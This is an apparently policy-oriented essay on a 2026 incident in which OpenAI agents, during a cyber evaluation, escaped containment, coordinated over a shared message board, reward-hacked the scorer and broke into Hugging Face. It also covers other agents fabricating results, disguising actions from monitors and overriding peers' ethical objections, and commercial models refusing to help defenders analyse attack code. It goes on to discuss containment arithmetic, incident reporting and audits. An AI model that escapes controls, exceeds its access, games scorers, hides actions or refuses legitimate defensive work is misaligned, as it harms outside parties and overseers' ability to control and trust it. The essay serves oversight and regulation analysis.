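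OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days to study what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

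The timeline below follows OpenAI's technical report and its shorter account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another on the shared service and reached the internet without permission | One internal team noticed in late May |
| 26 June to 4 July | Took administrator control of the service and overloaded it until it failed | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the test need not stop |
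| 5 to 7 July | | Took the service offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed cyber tests |
| 8 to 10 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Did not notice |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 13 to 19 July | Turned back to OpenAI's own networks and took administrator control of a research cluster | A security alert on 19 July led staff to the agents, and they made the link to Hugging Face the next day |

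Hugging Face cut off the intruding agents' access on 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to them. It credited the detection to tools that look for unusual behaviour in its own infrastructure, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*.

The agents tried to work out how OpenAI would score the test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Most of the agents had already got their flags by cheating. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their method too, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores. Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designer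 did not intend.

### The other incidents

Shortly before it admitted to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI disclosed that a model it was using internally kept trying to break out of its environment and often succeeded. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that the company had taken this model offline for months while it developed new safeguards and trained the model to follow its instructions better. OpenAI therefore treated this as a problem with both its controls and the model itself.

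The three breaches by Anthropic's Claude models look more like plain error. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the company had misconfigured the tests and that the breaches went back to April. Requiring developers to confirm before each run that a test cannot touch real systems would probably have prevented all three. Ordinary monitoring would have revealed them months earlier. A rule on the model's behavior would have helped only if Claude could tell that the systems were real.

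Better monitoring is the obvious remedy for the other breaches on the EFF's list, including that of the Australian healthcare system's website, because developers found most of them late. But monitoring shortens breaches more reliably than it prevents them.

The problem isn't confined to OpenAI and Anthropic, though Google and Meta have had less public attention. All four companies gave METR their most capable internal models and confidential information for a report published in May 2026. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some of those agents escaped from test environments or gave themselves wider permissions, and stronger controls could have stopped them. Others made up results. Isolation doesn't prevent this, because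 an agent can invent the outcome of an experiment without leaving its environment or opening a file it isn't allowed to open. Addressing it requires checking the agent's work or training a model that doesn't invent outcomes.

OpenAI tightened its controls after July, adding stricter isolation, continuous security testing and a new monitoring system, according to Infosecurity Magazine's August article *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past limits on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run. Two months of urgent work on containment had not kept every agent contained, although the company may not yet have applied every new control to that run, and a query to a chatbot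 is far less serious than a break-in.

### The case against the controls

Several events in the timeline support the EFF's view that ordinary security would have prevented or limited the Hugging Face breach. In June, OpenAI's tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents that were using the shared service to communicate and move around the network, yet the test continued. A rule requiring companies to stop a test when agents leave their environment, and not to resume it until someone can explain how they got out, might well have prevented the attack two weeks later. After the service failed in July, OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests within days. The leaders who handled that failure did not understand what the message board was, although another team had seen activity on it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company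 had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

Some of the faults were basic. Many test workloads used the same login for the shared service, which security engineers have advised against for decades. OpenAI also concedes in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. It had a reason to run the test without filters that block attacks, which would have spoiled a measurement of how well the models attack. But it could have left on monitoring that only alerts staff, which doesn't have to interfere with the measurement.

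Klonick takes this reading furthest. She quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". In her view the agents escaped because people failed to contain them, and Congress should regulate containment through compulsory incident reports, independent audits, security standards for internal tests and liability for harm to outsiders. She is sceptical of the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled the day after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require large developers to build the means to shut their systems down. Her doubt seems right for this case, because OpenAI could have stopped its own test at any time but had no rule telling on-call staff to do so.

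Klonick wrote in July, four weeks before the detailed reports appeared, and they complicate her picture of an open door. The agents got out partly through flaws in another company's software that its maker didn't know about and so couldn't have patched. Good security practice assumes that such flaws exist and puts further barriers behind the first. The reports suggest that OpenAI built too few barriers and ignored its alarms. That would still be a failure of controls, but a less careless one than Klonick describes.

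She also writes that most existing and proposed rules don't cover a developer's internal use of its models. California's SB 53 partly covers it, but because each company writes its own framework, the law wouldn't necessarily have required anyone to stop the test in June.

One weakness in the EFF's claim is that its evidence on whether better security would have worked comes mainly from OpenAI, the company whose security failed. Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues also rely on a METR report, but it doesn't cover how effective the safeguards were, because METR's investigators had agreed with OpenAI to leave that out. OpenAI has some reason to blame its controls, since they are faster to fix than a model. As Klonick points out, it also has a reason to stress how capable its agents were, because that advertises the product.

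### The case against the model

Agents took part in the attack even though they had written in their working notes, which a model produces before it acts, that it was outside their task. One described using a leaked credential against an outside company as "potentially outside intended scope" and carried on. Wijk and colleagues found that, of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. The agents reasoned that research into cheating would be useful to all of them, and they were generally inclined to help their peers.

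Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reported that when some agents objected on ethical grounds, others continued in their place. In one case, an agent paused over whether to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Individual objections are weak protection in a group of 533 agents. If nine in ten had refused, about 53 could still have continued, and all the agents could use what any one of them achieved.

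In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI writes that it first understood the breach mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. "Misaligned" means pursuing something other than what the developer wanted. OpenAI attributes this behaviour to reward hacking, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

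The two readings are harder to separate because of how the model acquired these tendencies. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board and the unintended internet access were open. During a training run that contributed to this model, agents increasingly probed their environments for hidden files and weak points, and training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to do the same in its tests. If so, poor isolation in the spring helped produce an unsafe model by the summer, and a rule on controls during training would have improved the model as well.

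A rule on the model itself might require a developer to measure how often the model leaves its assigned task, especially when the task is impossible, before running it in risky tests. Some of this information was available, since OpenAI could see the rising rates when it looked after the incident. But by then it had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, and the same search in June might have found much less.

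Mowshowitz argues that better safeguards won't be enough while models keep improving, and that developers have to fix their training so that models stop behaving this way. He adds that nobody knows how. A legal requirement to prove that a model won't attempt an escape could therefore be impossible to meet, and in practice would ban training such models. Some people want such a ban. Legislators who don't could require developers to measure a model's tendency to attempt escape, report it, and restrict how they use a model that scores badly.

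The test was also faulty, because ExploitGym unintentionally included impossible tasks and the agents had no good way to give up. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, thought the roughly 200 impossible tasks were the most notable detail of the incident. Removing them, or letting agents report that a task can't be done, would be easy. It might have prevented this attack without any change to the controls or the model, though it wouldn't help when a customer unknowingly asks for something impossible.

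### Counting the escapes

A simple formula combines the two readings:

expected escapes = runs × chance that the model attempts an escape × chance that the controls fail when it does

The numbers below are invented, with one million runs in every case.

| Case | Chance of an attempt | Chance that controls fail | Expected escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Model attempts half as often | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 | 5 |
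| Controls fail half as often | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 5 |
| Somebody steals the weights, or the developer publishes them | 1 in 1,000 | Certain | 1,000 |
| More capable model, same controls | 1 in 500 | 1 in 25 | 80 |

Halving the chance that a model attempts something harmful does as much good as halving the chance that controls fail. In theory, then, good controls can make up for a badly behaved model while its developer still holds it, and it makes sense to prioritize whichever chance is easier to halve. After the spring of 2026, that was probably the chance that controls fail, because OpenAI had left so many basic faults unfixed.

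Once a model has been stolen or published, the developer's controls no longer apply, but better behaviour still reduces escapes unless somebody retrains the model. For example, halving the number of attempts would cut 1,000 escapes to 500. The formula also leaves out the case where a thief wants the model to attack, which makes the chance of an attempt close to one.

The formula gives an average, which can mislead. At the starting point the model makes about 1,000 attempts. If each attempt meets separate controls that fail independently 1% of the time, the developer should expect around ten escapes, and the chance of none is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If all the attempts meet the same controls, and one flaw lets every agent through, there is a 99% chance of no escapes and a 1% chance of 1,000. The average is ten either way, but with shared controls the developer would most likely see no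 escapes before a disaster.

The Hugging Face breach was much closer to the shared case, because agents posted what they had found and others used it. Layers of control can also fail together. Two barriers that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred if they fail independently, but one time in ten if the same weakness opens both. One lesson OpenAI draws in its technical report is that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack should be independent of one another.

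### Why both chances can rise together

In the last row of the table, a model improvement doubles the chance of an attempt and quadruples the chance that controls fail, so expected escapes rise eightfold, from 10 to 80. To get back to 10 through controls alone, the developer would need controls that fail against the new model one time in 200 instead of one in 25.

Controls are likely to fail more often because the skill that makes a model useful for security work also helps it find holes in its own environment. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable within six months. If those agents have the same motivations, she expects them to try their hardest to find the remaining holes.

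Attempted breaches could become more common because developers want models that persist. The agents behind the Hugging Face breach used an unusually large amount of reasoning on their tasks, and OpenAI found that some agents tried riskier strategies as they put in more effort. An agent that gives up after ten minutes will rarely attack another company, but it is also less useful.

The UK's AI Security Institute has measured something close to this chance. According to Mowshowitz, it found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempted to cheat on its tests 7.8% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% of the time. Both rates are far above the one in 1,000 in the table, but they come from demanding tests and count every kind of cheating, so neither should be used in the formula without adjustment. However, two earlier OpenAI models most often cheated by attacking a system other than the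 target, which is close to what happened at Hugging Face.

Better models won't necessarily break rules or get past security more often. Developers can train models to break rules less often, and OpenAI has added measures to its training to discourage reward hacking and deception. Defenders can also use better models, and OpenAI expects its own models to do most of its security work soon. It now aims for an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, whereas in July the alert that exposed the agents came 11 days after they returned to the internet.

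But if models handle the defence, the controls also depend on how models behave. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, including one built on a model that took part in the hack. Cotra told Axios that the researchers don't think it deceived them but can't confirm that. About 7% of the transcripts they examined contained actions that an agent had disguised. All of the disguises they saw were small tests aimed at the automated scorer, not at people. A monitor that missed the disguise in such a record would be checking a false account.

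Cotra proposes uniformly enforced minimum standards that lead developers to train models with no motive to cheat. For a regulator, the practical difference between these standards and security rules is probably how long they stay adequate. Ordinary security could have stopped or shortened most of the breaches of 2026. But an isolation standard that was adequate in 2026 could be inadequate by 2028, and regulators who rely on it alone will have to keep raising it as fast as models improve.

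### Refusals that hampered the defenders

Safer models can also make a breach worse. When Hugging Face investigated the intrusion, it asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attackers' code, and they refused. The providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish a company analysing an attack from a criminal preparing one, according to Zenity's *Refused at the Worst Moment*. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on its own hardware. OpenAI's agents, meanwhile, were working without the filters that OpenAI applies to its products.

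Zenity sells security products for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the story, but the problem it describes is real. A law that judged models by how reliably they refuse dangerous requests would push developers towards blocking anything that looks like attack code. Most people who handle attack code for a living are defenders, and they would lose help during an emergency. The law would not hinder attackers who used an open-weight model or a company's unfiltered internal one. The episode also counts in favour of open-weight models, since Hugging Face needed one to analyse its own evidence.

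This argument counts more against crude refusals than against safety rules. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face thinks guardrails are the wrong idea, as Mark Stockley observes in a ReversingLabs piece, but both have found the balance hard to get right. A model that follows its instructions and stays out of other people's systems can still help a defender read malicious code. The refusals concern what a model will tell people, whereas the July breach concerned what agents did on their own, so a law could be strict about agents' conduct and more relaxed about answers to defenders.

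Access controls can also help. After the breach, OpenAI brought Hugging Face into a trusted access programme, which lets approved organisations use its models' defensive abilities. This works fairly well for a well-known company but less well for a small hospital that has never heard of the programme, because the checks need to happen before an attack.

### Matching safeguards to permissions

A possible compromise is to tighten an agent's safeguards as its permissions widen. An agent that can only read documents in a sealed environment would need little supervision. One that can browse the internet, spend money or change live systems would need constant monitoring, temporary logins with limited access, and perhaps a person's approval for its riskiest actions. OpenAI already requires enhanced monitoring for advanced models that can use external tools, and by November it was monitoring all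 internal uses that involve tools, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported.

Improving controls on the few runs with network access can prevent more escapes than perfecting controls on all the others. Suppose a company does a million runs, and the model attempts an escape in one run in 1,000. Controls fail once in 1,000 attempts on the 950,000 runs without network access, and once in 20 on the 50,000 runs with it. The expected number of escapes is then 0.95 from the runs without access and 2.5 from the runs with it, so a twentieth of the runs accounts for nearly three quarters of the escapes. Halving the failure rate on the runs with access would prevent 1.25 escapes, while perfect controls on the others would prevent 0.95.

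The proposal suits regulators too, because permissions are settings that a company chooses and can write down. A rule based on them would treat a cautious bank and a reckless start-up differently without anyone having to decide whether their models are "safe". It would also be less of a burden on the many businesses that use agents for routine work.

The Hugging Face breach shows where a rule that set safeguards by an agent's permissions on paper would fall short. OpenAI had not given those agents internet access, and they got it anyway. The rule would have put them in the sealed group, with lighter supervision. Safeguards have to account for the access an agent could obtain as well as the access its operator has granted, and what it could obtain depends on how good the model is at breaking in. Developers measure that ability by testing the model with its filters off, so the safeguards around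 a new model's first tests have to be strong enough for a model whose abilities nobody has measured yet.

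## How well the harm from each kind of failure can be measured

Security rules are appealing largely because there is evidence of the harms they address. The EFF asked legislators to act on risks that incidents had already shown. Agencies catalog software flaws, victims of break-ins report their losses, and insurers pay claims. Nobody has similar records for a model that escapes its developer's control and causes a disaster. Regulating the harm we can measure first makes sense only if the records measure harm accurately, regulators can use them to judge which rules would reduce it, and the harms without records are smaller.

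### Counting flaws

An authorised organisation can give a software security flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number so that everybody refers to it by the same name. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025.

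Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI tools. The number of entries therefore mainly reflects how hard people are looking for flaws. It can rise while the public becomes safer, because criminals have less time to use a flaw that a researcher reports and the maker fixes.

Each CVE entry also contains less information than it used to. NIST runs the US database that adds severity scores and lists of affected products to these entries. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and although NIST processed a record of nearly 42,000 in 2025, it couldn't keep up. Since April 2026 it has prioritized the flaws it considers most critical and set aside most of its backlog. Severity scores don't measure harm anyway. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that security teams also need to know whether attackers are using a flaw, whether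 the affected machine is exposed and what the business would lose.

Flaws that attackers have actually used are closer to harm, but the three main counts are far apart:

| Who counts | Period in 2026 | Flaws that attackers have used |
|---|---|---|
| Google | January to August | 141 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | To 27 November | 324 added to its catalogue |
| VulnCheck | To mid-November | 1,363 added to its catalogue |

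Google found that attackers had used 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4%, six times as high, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). The two figures cover different periods, but that can't explain a gap this wide.

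Attackers are using more flaws than before, though how many they are using is less clear. Google counted 141 in eight months, already more than its 127 for all of 2025. The table lists 324 additions to the CISA catalogue, while KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) gives 224 for 2025. That 224 probably covers only the same months as the 324, because SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026) gives 245 for the whole of 2025. The 324 is higher than both.

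Even these counts give every flaw the same weight, so one that could spoil the food in hundreds of shops counts as much as one that someone used once to vandalise a website. Clubic describes a sabotage campaign against the refrigerators of about 700 French supermarkets, and France attributes the campaign to a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Investigators found a type of refrigeration controller among the compromised equipment, and VulnCheck published 14 flaws in a controller from the same range.

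According to Google's researchers, cloud companies often fix flaws in their own systems without requesting a CVE number. Developers run most of the leading AI models as cloud services, so the CVE catalogue is likely to miss many flaws in the systems that frontier regulation targets.

### Counting money

The main official American figure for losses comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints and losses of $20.877 billion, up 26% from 2024.

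Most of that money has little to do with computer security. About 85% of it was lost to fraud, in which criminals used the internet to trick people, including $8.6 billion lost to fake investments. The crimes that the FBI groups separately as cyber threats (ransomware, data breaches, malware, botnets and the hijacking of phone numbers) account for about $518 million, or 2.5% of the total. Some other categories also involve intrusions, such as when a fraudster sends a fake invoice from a hacked mailbox, but most of the $21 billion that a legislator might quote in support of stronger network security was lost to scams.

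The intrusion figures are also much too low. The report lists 3,611 ransomware complaints with losses of $32.3 million, or about $9,000 each, far less than a week without computers costs a hospital. The FBI says the figure normally excludes lost business, wages, equipment and repair costs. Some victims report no loss, and the figure omits cases reported directly to FBI field offices.

The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is more than seven times the FBI's figure. The federation campaigns for consumers, and its estimate depends on assumptions about how many victims don't report their losses, but the FBI's caveats also suggest that the official number is low.

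### What insurers failed to learn

Insurers should have better data than the police, because they see the losses after an attack and can ask what went wrong. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to work out how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped insurers would use their claims to find out which defences worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them, much as fire insurers encourage sprinklers.

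The cyber insurance market grew, but the expected discounts for good security mostly never came. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) gives several reasons. Companies rarely had to report attacks other than breaches of personal data. Attackers also changed their methods, so last year's claims were a poor guide to next year's. Insurers relied on questionnaires, which might ask whether a company used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone) but not whether some old accounts still lacked it. Most insurers set prices by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spent heavily on security would often pay the same premium as a careless competitor.

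Ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020, showing how little insurers knew about the risk. Those that hadn't expected the surge doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that even insurers' own claims files don't reliably record which safeguards a victim had in place. The lawyers whom insurers supply to oversee the investigation sometimes don't want anyone to write this down, in case a plaintiff uses it in court. An insurer can therefore know what an attack cost without knowing whether the victim had the control that was supposed to prevent it.

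Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries about cyber risk with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard, and Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require it. But requiring a control doesn't necessarily show how much it reduces losses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to check whether customers' controls were real.

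The controls may still work. Engineers can explain without claims data why an isolated computer is harder to attack. But twenty years of cyber insurance have produced surprisingly little evidence of how much such controls reduce harm. That weakens the argument from measurement, because a regulator needs to know how much each rule would reduce the harm as well as how large the harm is.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder to insure than computer networks. Insurers can study crashes of self-driving cars, because crashes are public and fairly frequent. They will struggle with an agent that transfers money to the wrong account, or with malware that a criminal wrote using a chatbot, since the victim may never find out that AI was involved. Start-ups are competing to help insurers price AI risk or to offer cover for it. An employee of one names four of them in a post on the website of the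 Institute for Law & AI, and asks whether outside checks could turn into box-ticking.

For this reason Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require audits, tests and reports early, rather than wait for lawsuits and insurance premiums to make AI companies careful. The United States passed a general law on reporting cyber incidents only in 2022, twenty years after California first required companies to disclose breaches of personal data. Their account also suggests that an AI incident report should list the safeguards in place and whether each one worked.

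### Flaws without a patch

The CVE system works well for an ordinary bug. A researcher reports it privately, the maker writes a fix, and the public entry tells users which versions to replace. Dempsey (2021) argued in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* that existing disclosure policies should cover AI too, because AI models are software. In 2022, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, helped convene a workshop of experts, which also recommended extending existing security processes to AI.

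Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) reply in *Mind the Gap* that this is "doomed to fail". Blocking one harmful prompt may leave thousands of others that work. Engineers often can't patch a model as they would ordinary software, so waiting a few months before publishing a flaw doesn't help much. Many other models probably have the same weakness, so finding it in one model reveals little about that model in particular. Other researchers may be unable to check the finding because the company keeps the model and its training data secret.

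How serious the flaw is also depends on where people use the model. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of an attack that makes a vision system confuse red with green. At a supermarket checkout, the error might lead to a charge for the wrong apples, but in a self-driving car it could kill someone.

Bieringer and colleagues suggest recording which weaknesses attackers actually exploit, since experts already know what kinds exist. Companies could share harmful inputs in batches, which each could use when it next strengthens its systems. Where a model is secret, researchers could demonstrate the same weakness on a public one. Bieringer and colleagues also want an independent body to oversee reporting.

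The existing system for cataloguing software flaws has adapted best to the ordinary software around AI models. Google tracked 2,076 flaws in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, and attackers had verifiably used only a handful of them. Half of those disclosed in 2026 were in tools for building and coordinating agents, where an attacker can sometimes use prompt injection to run code. These flaws fit the catalogue because the tool's maker can stop the tool from running the code, even if the model still follows the injected prompt.

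Much less has changed for the models themselves. MITRE has started a scheme for sharing AI security incidents. CISA has proposed a new framework for the CVE programme, without deadlines, but IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) says it aims for more accurate and complete records, and experts in the article give the volume of flaws as the main reason for it. CVE records still have no standard label for flaws that AI discovered, which would be much simpler than describing a flaw in a model. So a legislator who looks at the catalogue will see plenty of evidence about insecure software and very little about models that anyone can manipulate, the weakness that worries critics of laboratory-focused security.

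### Counting the harm that models do

The current version of *Mind the Gap* compares nine databases of AI incidents as they stood in June 2025. The largest, from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had more than 4,500 entries. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, had more than 1,000, and MITRE's collection of case studies had 31.

Most of these databases depend on press reports and research papers. A fatal crash will probably be recorded, but a family that wrongly loses a benefit because of a faulty algorithm probably won't be unless a journalist hears about it. The databases also don't record how often people use each system without trouble. If reported incidents double while use triples, the technology may have become safer per use, but nobody could tell that from the database alone.

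The OECD's draft format for incident reports has 29 fields, including who suffered harm and how badly, but none covers an attacker or the weakness they exploited. CVE entries describe the weakness but not who was harmed. A researcher couldn't use either to find out how much jailbreaks harmed the public in a year.

Some harms unrelated to hacking are easy to count. Injuries are the clearest case, because police and hospitals record them. Fraud is the next clearest for governments that treat misuse as a safety matter. In 2025 the FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time, recording 22,364 with losses of $893 million. It thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise that AI was involved. The Consumer Federation estimates AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion.

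Harm from discrimination can also be counted, but usually only by someone who holds the records. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, with equally good finances, and an AI system refuses 200 from one group and 260 from the other. The second group has suffered about 60 extra refusals. The bank or its regulator can work this out quickly, but none of the 260 can tell whether she is among the 60, so probably none of them will report an incident.

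Proposals about frontier AI often leave out these countable harms. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examined the framework that OpenAI proposed to Congress in June. She found that it limits safety to the most severe risks (cyber-attacks, weapons, loss of control and AI that improves itself) and omits privacy, discrimination and fraud. She calls this choice defensible, because the risks it covers could lead to catastrophe, and also convenient for developers. It leaves a safety regulator with the subjects that have the least data. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or self-improvement.

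No AI catastrophe has happened, so there is no data on how often they occur. A few years without one are only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe were p a year, the chance of four years in a row without one would be (1 − p)^4. Even if p were one in two, that would be about 6%, so four such years can rule out only extremely high risks. The models also change every year, so the safe behaviour of a 2023 chatbot is little evidence that an agent in 2027 will be safe.

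The worst security failures are also hard to measure. Schwarcz and Wolff note that many cyber insurers refuse to cover state-sponsored attacks or attacks on critical infrastructure, partly because a single event could hit most of their customers at once. Insurance data therefore mostly covers ordinary hacking and can't replace the forecasts Brundage uses to argue for guarding model weights.

### What counts as an incident

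Compulsory reporting is the obvious way to get better data, but it is hard to define in law what companies must report. The 2022 US law on cyber incidents deals with familiar events such as ransomware and left the details to CISA, yet Khan writes that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Khan expects the phrase "critical safety incident" in OpenAI's framework to run into the same problem.

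The invented developer from the discussion of escapes shows the difficulty. Its agents do a million runs a year, attempt to leave their environment in 1,000 of them and succeed in ten. Suppose that one of the ten reaches another company's computers and nobody gets hurt. The number of reports depends entirely on the definition:

| The law requires a report when | Reports in the year |
|---|---|
| An agent attempts to escape | 1,000 |
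| An agent escapes | 10 |
| An agent reaches someone else's system | 1 |
| Somebody dies or suffers an injury | 0 |

The last definition is the easiest to apply, and California and the EU both lean towards it, but it excludes the near misses that a regulator could learn most from, including the Hugging Face breach. The first definition would catch nearly everything, but it could produce more reports than officials can read, as has happened at NIST. It also penalises good monitoring, because a developer that doesn't look for attempts has none to report.

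Some laws require companies to judge whether an event could have caused serious harm. That is the right question, but the company has to answer it when it has the most reason to say no. Regulators might do better to use two of the definitions at once. Developers could report within days when an agent reaches an outside system, whether or not it does damage, and report attempts in batches every few months, much as Bieringer and colleagues suggest for harmful inputs. Officials would still need to define an attempt, but a mistake in that definition would matter less if it only changed a quarterly total.

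### Four intrusions and one catastrophe

Suppose a company suffers four intrusions a year and each costs $250,000, for a total of $1 million. A control that costs $300,000 a year and halves the number of intrusions saves $500,000. The company is $200,000 a year better off, so a regulator could reasonably require the control.

The calculation depends on the control halving the losses. The control pays for itself only if it prevents at least 30% of them. If it prevents 20%, the company spends $300,000 to save $200,000. Cyber insurers have struggled to find out how much real controls reduce losses, so even the measurable side of the comparison is less certain than the arithmetic makes it seem.

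Now suppose that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and that experts put its chance somewhere between one in a million and one in a hundred each year. The last column shows what it would be worth paying each year for a measure that halves the chance:

| Chance in a year | Expected cost per year | Value of halving the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | $500,000 |
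| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $5 million |
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $500 million |

At the lowest estimate of its probability, the catastrophe matters a tenth as much as the intrusions, and at the highest it matters a thousand times as much. The two matter equally if the annual chance of catastrophe is one in 100,000, and no existing data can show whether the true chance is higher or lower. Waiting won't settle the question quickly either. Even if the annual chance were one in a hundred, ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% likely. After those ten years, someone who began by thinking the highest and lowest estimates equally plausible would still give the highest a 47% chance of being correct.

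Leaving such an uncertain number out of the comparison amounts to treating it as zero. Someone who gives the lowest figure a 99% chance and the highest a 1% chance should still expect a yearly cost of about $10 million, ten times the cost of the intrusions, because the highest figure accounts for most of the average.

Sceptics fairly reply that anyone can make a risk look enormous by imagining a large enough disaster and refusing to call it impossible. The same arithmetic would support spending against any number of invented catastrophes. People who want rules on this basis should be able to describe how the disaster would happen and which step their rule would block. They also need some reason to think the rule would halve the chance of disaster, and there is even less evidence of this for most model safety measures than for security controls.

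The example also compares one company's losses with a disaster that would affect a whole country. If 10,000 companies each lost $1 million a year, intrusions would cost $10 billion, more than the expected cost of the catastrophe even if its probability were one in a hundred. But a bad pandemic could cost far more than $100 billion. With invented inputs, either harm can come out larger, and nobody has real inputs for catastrophes.

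A government that knows what intrusions cost, and roughly how much a control reduces them, can require the control without first settling the debate about catastrophe. It can also check a few years later whether the rule worked and drop it if it didn't. Those are strong reasons to pass such rules early, and they would apply equally to rules on discrimination in lending or crashes of self-driving cars. But a well-documented harm may still be smaller than one that is harder to measure.

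Regulators can learn something about rare disasters by measuring the steps that would lead to one. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and backup generators, which fail often enough to count. AI developers could count how often agents attempt to escape and how often the controls stop them, and the reporting rules above would supply some of those figures. The chance that an escaped agent would cause a catastrophe would remain a guess, so the estimate of the overall risk would be at least as uncertain.

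## What auditors can verify about controls and about models

Cyber insurers usually asked customers whether they had a safeguard and trusted the answer. Auditors check the answer against evidence, and they already know how to do this for most security controls. Nobody has an equally settled way to inspect a model. Simple controls are therefore easier to audit than models, but this advantage shrinks as a rule gets closer to what the public cares about, which is whether a skilled attacker or a skilled model could get past the controls.

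### Auditing one control

If a developer's safety framework says that two people must approve every copy of the model weights, the auditor first has to turn this into a test that the developer could fail. The test has to settle, for example, whether a nightly backup counts as a copy and whether a manager can approve her own request from a second account. If the framework promises only "appropriate access controls", the auditor has little to test, because almost any evidence would fit.

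The auditor then needs a list of every copy made during the year. The list should come from the storage servers, because a list from the approval system would omit copies made by anyone who bypassed it. The auditor should also check that the servers' logging ran all year and that the staff under audit couldn't edit the logs. OpenAI recommended something similar for agents in September 2026, advising developers to keep transcripts of agents' actions in storage that nobody can overwrite, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

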